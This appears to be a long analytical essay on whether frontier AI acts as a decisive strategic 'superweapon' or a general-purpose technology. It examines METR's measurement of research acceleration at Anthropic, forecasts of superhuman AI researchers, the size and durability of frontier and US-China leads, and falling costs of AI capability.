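| Thresholds | A laboratory announces AGI, and the balance of power changes little over the next year | A state gains the power to coerce its rivals soon after reaching some level of AI, and keeps it |
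| Human skill | Trained teams with ordinary tools stay close to AI at political forecasting, and at persuading people to act against their own interests | AI clearly and repeatedly beats such teams at these tasks |
| Rival governments | Trailing states copy, buy and adopt | Trailing states take serious risks to sabotage the leader, even though they could copy its models |

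## Whether AI-automated research speeds itself up

AI that makes researchers faster is useful whether it is a superweapon or a general-purpose technology. The superweapon argument also requires each improvement in AI to make the next one arrive sooner, so that the leading laboratory pulls away from its rivals faster than they can copy it. Most of the other steps in the argument depend on this. Under the rough formula for a military lead given earlier, a one-year head start gives a lead of only one year in weapons technology if AI doubles the pace of research, but nine years if AI multiplies the pace by ten.

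Continued acceleration in one laboratory's research would not by itself prove the superweapon view, because a rival that reached the same stage a few months later would accelerate too. But the view loses most of its support, at least outside cyber operations, if the acceleration fades.

### When progress feeds on itself

Economists describe the feedback with an equation for the growth of software. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then, with a constant k:

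growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as the laboratory can hire. Once AI does it, better software also means more labour from the same chips. If L grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A becomes k × A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1.

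Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.2. When the software level doubles, so does the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace of growth by 2^0.6, or 1.52. But new ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies the pace by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71. Together, these effects make growth about 7% faster, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If λ is 0.4 and β is still 0.5, r is 0.8. The larger workforce then multiplies the pace by 1.32, and each doubling takes about 107% as long as the one before.

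With an r of 1.2, progress speeds up over years, not overnight. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes a little over six months, and all ten take seven and a half years. With an r of 0.8, the tenth takes about 22 months and all ten take nearly fourteen years. The two paths are similar for the first few doublings, so distinguishing them using only noisy benchmark scores could take years.

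Besides labour, research needs computing power for experiments, which the model has so far left out. A laboratory can't double its chips every time its software improves. If labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C) matter equally, √(L × C) replaces L in the equation. With λ at 0.6 and C fixed, doubling the AI workforce multiplies the pace by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23, which no longer makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

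In this case, if computing power grows at a rate c, software growth with automated research settles at 0.3c/(0.5 − 0.3), or 1.5c. With a fixed human staff, it would settle at 0.3c/0.5, or 0.6c. Automating the research therefore makes software progress 2.5 times faster in the long run, but progress doesn't keep accelerating beyond that. A laboratory that has doubled its pace could be on its way to an intelligence explosion or most of the way to a faster but steady pace.

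### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct outside measurement of the pace so far. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to a German reprint of the study, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic showed METR data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding the company up, and its forecasts for future models.

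METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. The 1.9-fold increase mentioned earlier (interval 1.5 to 2.8) is in how fast scores rose on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It means that Anthropic made about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

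The estimate depends on debatable choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The estimated speedup can also depend heavily on when the faster period is assumed to start. At the launch of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's index showed growth rising 1.86-fold with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold with the break one model later, which left very little data after it.

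METR's figure also rests partly on models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. He thinks the internal models rule out that argument. Several strong models in a row are harder to dismiss than one, but they all come from Anthropic, which also supplied their scores on its own index.

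Anthropic's index, the AECI, may suit this question better than Epoch's. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it contains more coding and more tasks in which a model works as an agent, whereas progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's index at the top end. Coding is closer to the daily work of an AI laboratory. But the AECI still covers mostly tasks that a computer can check, and METR lists this among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

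Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

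The most important gap concerns bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, data or computing power, including for experiments, would hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months. Such a shortage could stop research from accelerating and leave it at a steady pace, so its absence would be important. But thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and that METR had changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and did not trust its latest view.

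### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic did not get faster by increasing its training compute more quickly than before. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes had a large part in the speed-up of late 2025. The 80% applies only to the excess over the old pace:

pace from AI alone = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

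AI alone therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gets 1.7 from METR's study. If the true total were 1.3, the same calculation would give 1.24, and if it were 3, 2.6. METR's result is good evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but weak evidence on whether the effect is modest or huge.

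Other estimates from 2026 were mostly lower. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August report. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration.

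In the autumn, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more, and that for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than Haiku's because METR had data from newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A laboratory that was speeding up its own research would produce rising estimates like these, but the estimates share much of their data, and each new batch of scores can change a short trend considerably.

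### What the laboratories measure themselves

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

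The same problem affects counts of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers added eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under every standard economic model such an increase would more than double researchers' total output, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. In a simple model where code has a weight of one third in a researcher's output, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3) = 2. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The assumption about the value of a line is doubtful, since AI can write far more lines than a task needs.

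Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The company said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how they rate could account for some of the rise. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress, because if people keep the hardest decisions, the last few per cent of the work may matter more than all the rest.

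OpenAI measures whether its models can finish research tasks without help. On 18 November 2026, it reported that their success rate on tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. The gains were uneven across tasks, and task selection may explain part of them. If researchers learn which tasks a model can handle and give it more of those, its success rate rises even if the model stays the same.

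Even if the 46% is accurate, people would still do much of the work. If a project consists of five such tasks, and success on one doesn't affect the others, AI would complete the project alone about 2% of the time, compared with 0.06% in March. That thirtyfold increase helps explain how AI could go quickly from assisting people to doing entire projects. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

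*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

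She may be right, but METR's estimates are inconclusive. The interval for the total includes values well below 2, and the estimate for AI alone is 1.7, though the threshold does not require AI alone to double the pace. The filing is only modest evidence either way, because a company has reason to disclose a risk before it materialises, and a company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its technology is improving quickly.

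### How well the sceptical evidence has aged

The best-known sceptical result comes from a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI, according to *研究*, the Chinese version of METR's research page. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. METR has since had to change the design of its next trial because AI use had become so widespread that it distorted the selection of participants and tasks.

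The trial's evidence that people misjudge their own productivity has held up better. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The workers estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own productivity before.

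METR (2026) made a similar point in May in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because an internal survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions. METR also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, however, METR no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence.

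Sceptics can cite this review as a reason to distrust Anthropic's surveys, but it doesn't suggest that the acceleration is small. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Six months later, METR found a speed-up much like this at Anthropic. Most of the help still came from AI assisting people, and AI made few contributions fully autonomously.

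November's findings count more heavily against Ramez Naam's argument. In September 2026 he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat and asked where the intelligence explosion was. OpenAI's new figures show a large rise on tasks of two to four hours, even if the choice of tasks inflated it somewhat. Naam's broader point, that real research is much messier than a benchmark, is still reasonable. METR's main figure comes from an index of well-specified tasks, so it can't refute that point.

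In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 on messier work. They gave the agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers and had the papers' authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both AI-written papers. Two papers are a tiny sample, and Anthropic has trained better models since the study appeared in July, but nothing METR or OpenAI published in November contradicts the result. METR's own staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in their November tests useful. METR found a similar gap in ordinary programming in March 2026, when it reported that human maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests (METR, *Notes*).

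The evidence is consistent with AI doing much of the engineering in a laboratory while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Such a laboratory can work much faster than before. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on how soon AI takes over those tasks too, and on how much the remaining human work slows the rest until then.

METR's study weakens the doubt about the feedback's strength less than it weakens the others. The economist Tom Cunningham and his colleague Parker Whitfill discussed this doubt in July 2026, in a note on a new paper that models whether AI's help with research could make acceleration self-sustaining. Weak feedback can still produce a large one-off gain, as the example with scarce computing power shows, so finding that one laboratory works at twice its old pace doesn't refute the idea that the feedback is weak. Refuting it would take several further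 increases in pace without a matching surge in computing power or staff.

### Cotra's argument that the pace will keep rising

Cotra begins with how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double. AI capability, in her account, depends on training compute and on better algorithms and designs. If only the software part has sped up, it must have sped up by more than the total, which she puts at 2 to 3 times. Finding better software in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that:

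speed-up in labour = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Human hiring continues at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more extra labour to keep progress at its new pace. She compares this to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside, which is very different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

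Cotra's figure is close to the one Anthropic's staff report, 12 times. The agreement is weak confirmation, since METR gives the polls very little weight and Cotra calls her own estimate very uncertain. Before the Mythos announcement, *My picture of the present in AI* gave an outside estimate that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Cotra's formula, which takes the square root, would make software progress only about 1.26 times faster. Either AI's contribution grew enormously in about half a year, or one of the two estimates is far off.

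Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the researchers who build still better AI, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her formula also shows why it might not compound. If the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of labour, doubling the AI workforce makes progress about 41% faster. If doubling the software level also makes ideas so much harder to find that the pace would otherwise fall by 29%, the two effects cancel. Leaving aside growth in computing power, the acceleration compounds only if ideas get harder to find more slowly than this, or if each software doubling supplies much more than twice the useful labour. The second is possible because a better model may be able to do work that no number of copies of the old one could.

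### The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027

Lifland and colleagues forecast when superhuman AI researchers will arrive. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Before METR's study, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. Now they all expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

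They used several methods:

| What they extrapolate | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues, with no further gain from automation |
| Speed-ups reported by staff | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and keep growing exponentially |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Recent shifts continue, with no extra speed from automation |
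| How much each further ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 | July if automation mattered little a year ago, December if the staff reports are right |
| A simple model of an explosion in software | Sometime in 2027 | Software keeps accelerating even without faster growth in computing power |
| The group's main forecasting model, restricted to runs that match METR's study | February 2027 (median) | AI alone was already making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 |

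The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all the methods rely on METR's study or on Anthropic's data about itself. The restricted model needs the most caution. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues kept the simulated futures that reached this figure and discarded the rest. This is sensible if the figure is right, but if the true speed-up from AI is nearer 1.24, which METR's range allows, the method discards most of the realistic futures and keeps extreme ones. The forecast moves later when the group requires the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The group published quickly and warns that the modelling may contain errors.

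In February 2026, Kwa had published a simpler model, based on an earlier version of theirs, that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The two forecasts have different targets, but they were made within nine months of each other and differ by several years, which shows how sensitive such forecasts are to a few new measurements.

Most of the methods in the table do not require r to be above 1. They predict when AI will be able to replace human researchers, which could happen in 2027 even if progress then continued at a steady pace. Only the explosion model assumes the self-sustaining acceleration that the superweapon argument requires, so its results can't be evidence for that acceleration. The developer of a superhuman AI researcher also might not be the only one to have it for long. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps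 the model itself.

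## How large frontier leads are and how long they last

If a laboratory builds a superhuman AI researcher, it will have sole use of it only until its rivals catch up. How long that takes depends on who the rivals are. A company that wanted to dominate everyone would have to stay ahead of the other American laboratories, which are only weeks behind. The US government could draw on all of those laboratories, so the lead that matters to it is its lead over China, which is probably six to nine months. Smaller countries and companies have to wait for an open-weight model with the same ability, which in 2026 has taken at least four months.

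### The top laboratories

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026, which held the top score for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The top score rises by about 15 points a year, so a seven-week lead amounts to about two points, well within the margin of error. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, and Epoch's range for each score was more than ten points wide. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

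The count is also by model rather than by laboratory, and a laboratory that replaces its own best model keeps its lead. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row, first with o1-mini from September 2024 and then with o1 from December. Even so, no laboratory seems to have been alone at the frontier for a year since GPT-4.

In November 2026 the three leading laboratories were about level. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which also combines many benchmarks into one score, Fable 5.2 scored 65, Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61. Users disagreed about which model was best. Mowshowitz quotes one who says Neon solved problems that Fable 5.2 could not, and another who prefers Google's models for running and analysing experiments but Astra for writing fiction.

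This closeness is a little surprising, because METR found that Anthropic had been improving its models at nearly twice its old pace since October 2025. But Anthropic was behind in November 2025, when its Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6 on Epoch's scale, almost four points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Based on Fable 5's score in June, Anthropic had since gained about 21 points a year, and part of this was catching up. A laboratory can double its pace without pulling ahead if it started behind the others or if they speed up too.

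### How far behind is China?

In 2026, estimates of the frontier lead ranged from two to nine months. They differed mostly because they used different tests, models and units of measurement.

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier when it came out in April 2026 depend heavily on the tests used. By DeepSeek's own results, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and concluded that the model performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

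Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were not public, so developers could not easily tune their models to them. In one, the model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, and the other consists of abstract puzzles. Opus 4.6 scored 60% and 63% on these tests and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and 46%, although the two models were supposed to be equally capable. On a public set of hard science questions, they scored 91% and 90%. Tuning may explain part of this contrast. Another possible reason is that good models now get nearly everything right on the older public tests, so a better model can't score much higher.

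CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and outsiders can't inspect its private programming test. But it committed to its list of tests in advance, ran the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions. Epoch AI's index also puts DeepSeek V4 Pro more than eight months behind, with a score of 149.7, just below GPT-5's 150.

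The answer also depends on which model is used to represent China. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in the same week as DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored almost two points higher on Epoch's index. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and claimed that its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were no more than two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The July assessment does not list the abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek had done badly, so CAISI's two results do not establish that China had gained two months on the United States.

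A follower's lag is smallest on the day it releases a new model and then grows until its next release. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a 2026 blog post by yaroslavvb, measured the lag on release days and found that GLM-5.2 matched the Artificial Analysis index score of a model only 3.4 months older, but scored nine points below the best model at the time.

The most optimistic figure for China is a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October, reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), that Chinese models trailed by only 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The estimate compares scores on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where a newer DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. The percentage can't be converted into months, and near the top of a test, small differences in score can correspond to larger differences in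 ability. Only three of the 15 highest-ranked models were Chinese. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief puts the gap at two to three months but gives no method.

More recent reports suggest that the gap is growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, estimates that the gap could reach nine months. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, 18 fewer than Fable 5.2. This gap is not comparable with the one yaroslavvb found in June, which was half as large, because Artificial Analysis had since changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

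The most credible estimate of the lead is six to nine months, comparing models that both sides have released. The lower estimates rely on tests the follower chose or on a single benchmark, or they offer no evidence that anyone can check.

### Closed and open-weight models

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. The gap may have grown slightly, but the difference is within the margin of error.

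The four-month lag is shorter than the eight-point gap would suggest, because Epoch's rule for measuring the lag favors open-weight models. The frontier rises 15 points a year, so it gains only five in four months. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty, it recalculates all the scores many times with resampled benchmark results, and the open-weight model counts as caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag would be six months, or 7.5 points, which is much closer to the measured gap.

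Even six months may understate the lag, given the tuning to public tests mentioned earlier, and Epoch adds that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, a task few developers are likely to have trained for.

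This lag overlaps heavily with the one between the United States and China, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Including China's closed models made little difference in mid-2026. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 on Epoch's index in May, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June.

But the two lags have different consequences. If only China catches up, the United States faces one more capable rival. If an open-weight model catches up, the laboratory that had the capability first can no longer control who uses it, because any government or company with enough chips can run the open-weight model and its developer can't withdraw it.

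### Why rivals catch up

Followers have an easier job than leaders because they know what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering did much better at mathematics and code, but it did not publish the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published how it was trained, so other developers could learn from it.

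Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change employers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and researchers in San Francisco can switch laboratories without moving house. Far fewer leave for China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. Staff moves therefore erode American laboratories' leads over one another much more than they erode America's lead over China.

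A follower can also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. Distillation helps a follower approach the leader but not overtake it, and it may work less well for the hardest skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was significantly weaker than the newest frontier models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

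The fastest way to catch up is to steal the leading model's weights. Theft would eliminate the lag immediately, at least until the leader's next model, but the thief would still need enough chips to run many copies.

### What keeps a leader ahead

Chips are China's main problem. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin can do 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT when running models. Chinese companies had partly got around export controls by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the US Commerce Department has tightened the rules, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but Qian argues that this cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory.

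Secrecy may also protect leads more than it used to. Laboratories first train a model on text, mostly from the internet, and American and Chinese laboratories use largely the same text. In a second stage, post-training, they refine the model with specialised data and practice tasks that they can keep secret. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Distillation can reproduce some of what a model learns in post-training, so laboratories now hide their models' reasoning from users. Anthropic announced stronger defences in October.

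Automated research could strengthen both advantages. A laboratory with more chips could run more automated researchers, and stolen ideas would go out of date sooner. But an automated researcher would be worth far more to a thief than any model so far.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag meant a large gap in capability. CAISI scored the model at 800 points on its own scale and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, at 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On tasks that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

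As noted earlier, the same lag is a bigger gap when progress is faster:

gap in points = lag in months × points gained per year / 12

A four-month lag is a gap of 5 points if progress is 15 points a year, and 9.7 points if it is 29 points a year. The larger gap is more than the eight-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The figure of 29 comes from Anthropic's index, the AECI, and describes only Anthropic's models. It roughly equals 15 multiplied by METR's 1.9. The top score on the public ECI rose from 150 to 161.3 between August 2025 and April 2026, only about 16 points a year. If Anthropic's index accurately reflects the frontier as a whole, capability gaps are on their way to doubling, but the public scores through mid-2026 do not confirm this.

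It would also take time to find out whether a rival was keeping up. Suppose the leader's pace jumps from 15 to 29 points a year when its rival is four months behind. The rival might make the same jump four months later, or it might never make it:

| Months since the leader sped up | Rival speeds up four months later | Rival never speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months, 5 points behind | 4 months, 5 points behind |
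| 4 | 4 months, 9.7 points behind | 4 months, 9.7 points behind |
| 8 | 4 months, 9.7 points behind | 5.9 months, 14.3 points behind |
| 12 | 4 months, 9.7 points behind | 7.9 months, 19 points behind |

The lag is the same in both cases for the first four months. After eight months, the two lags still differ by less than two months, about the difference between Epoch's two ways of measuring the open-weight lag. An analyst who watched only the lag in months could easily fail to notice for most of a year that a rival was falling behind.

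### What lead would favour each view

When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. The size of lead that would support the superweapon view is just as hard to specify, and any threshold is partly a judgment. The lead has to persist after AI does most of the leader's research. Duration alone is not enough, since OpenAI led for almost a year with GPT-4 and gained no power over any state.

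There would be strong evidence for the superweapon view if the American lead over China exceeded twelve months and was still growing a year after an American laboratory had reached that stage. At 29 points a year, a twelve-month lead is more than the roughly 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The equivalent for a single company would be leading every other laboratory by at least ten points for a year in which each of them released a major new model. Ten points is about five times today's typical lead.

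The general-purpose view would gain most if, a year after that stage, Chinese laboratories were still no more than nine months behind and the gap in points had stopped growing. Under the rough formula for a military lead, an eight-month head start in AI becomes a 20-year lead in weapons technology only if AI makes weapons research 31 times as fast. With a head start of seven weeks, the time a model typically spends at the top, the research would have to be about 150 times as fast.

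Present leads favour the general-purpose view only slightly. People who expect a superweapon also expect a close race until AI takes over AI research, so the small gaps of November 2026 would not surprise them much. A steady lag of six to nine months with a growing gap in points would be harder to interpret. Rivals would be keeping pace in time, but each month of lead would mean a larger difference in capability, and the outcome would depend on whether the leader could do anything decisive before rivals caught up to its current level.

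## Whether capabilities become cheap and common or stay with a few firms

A rival that matches the leader's model gains little if it can't afford to run it. A given level of AI ability has become much cheaper every year since 2022, but the newest models have become more expensive to train and, on hard tasks, more expensive to use. The superweapon view mostly concerns these newest models, and the general-purpose view the cheap ones.

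### The price of a fixed level of ability

AI companies charge by the token, usually a few letters or a short word. A model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Few people would choose a model that weak now, but Epoch AI found that prices per token for higher levels of ability also fell, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions, for example, fell 40-fold a year.

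In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which measures the cost of reaching a given test score, counting all the tokens a model uses. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and puzzles. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a science test, after a correction for guessing, at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004.

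The price of an ability falls fastest when it is new. On average, the cost falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a given score, or about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive, but they don't test this. If they are right, a company's pricing power over any one ability lasts for months. These figures cover only models that people can buy, so they exclude any ability that a laboratory keeps to itself.

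*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall in prices across the whole market for text and code models, adjusted for ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. It did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Much of the disagreement comes from whose costs each study measures. Emberson and Roodman describe a customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears, which few real customers do. Zhu gives every listing equal weight, however few people use it. These differences can't fully explain the disagreement, because prices for even the cheapest of the more capable models in Zhu's data fell by a factor of only about 2.3 a year, though only seven models qualified at the start.

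Leaked test questions could also exaggerate the decline. Zhu found signs consistent with leaks into training data in six of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of the models but slowed the estimated decline to about 30% a year.

### Why a task can cost more when tokens cost less

Someone who needs a piece of work done cares about the cost of the finished work:

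cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

This assumes that the user can cheaply recognise a failed attempt and try again. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and agents reread files and retry steps that went wrong. If the price per token halves but a model uses ten times as many tokens, each attempt costs five times as much. Reasoning models can also cost more per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that their prices averaged 31.5 times those of other models. Prices for the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, while prices for flagship models showed almost no steady decline.

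A better model can cost more per attempt but less per success. If an old model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, each success costs $10. If a new model costs $3 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten, each success costs $3.33.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of reaching a given test score from token prices and the number of tokens models used. They found that this cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. For software engineering, they had too little data to establish that the cost fell at all.

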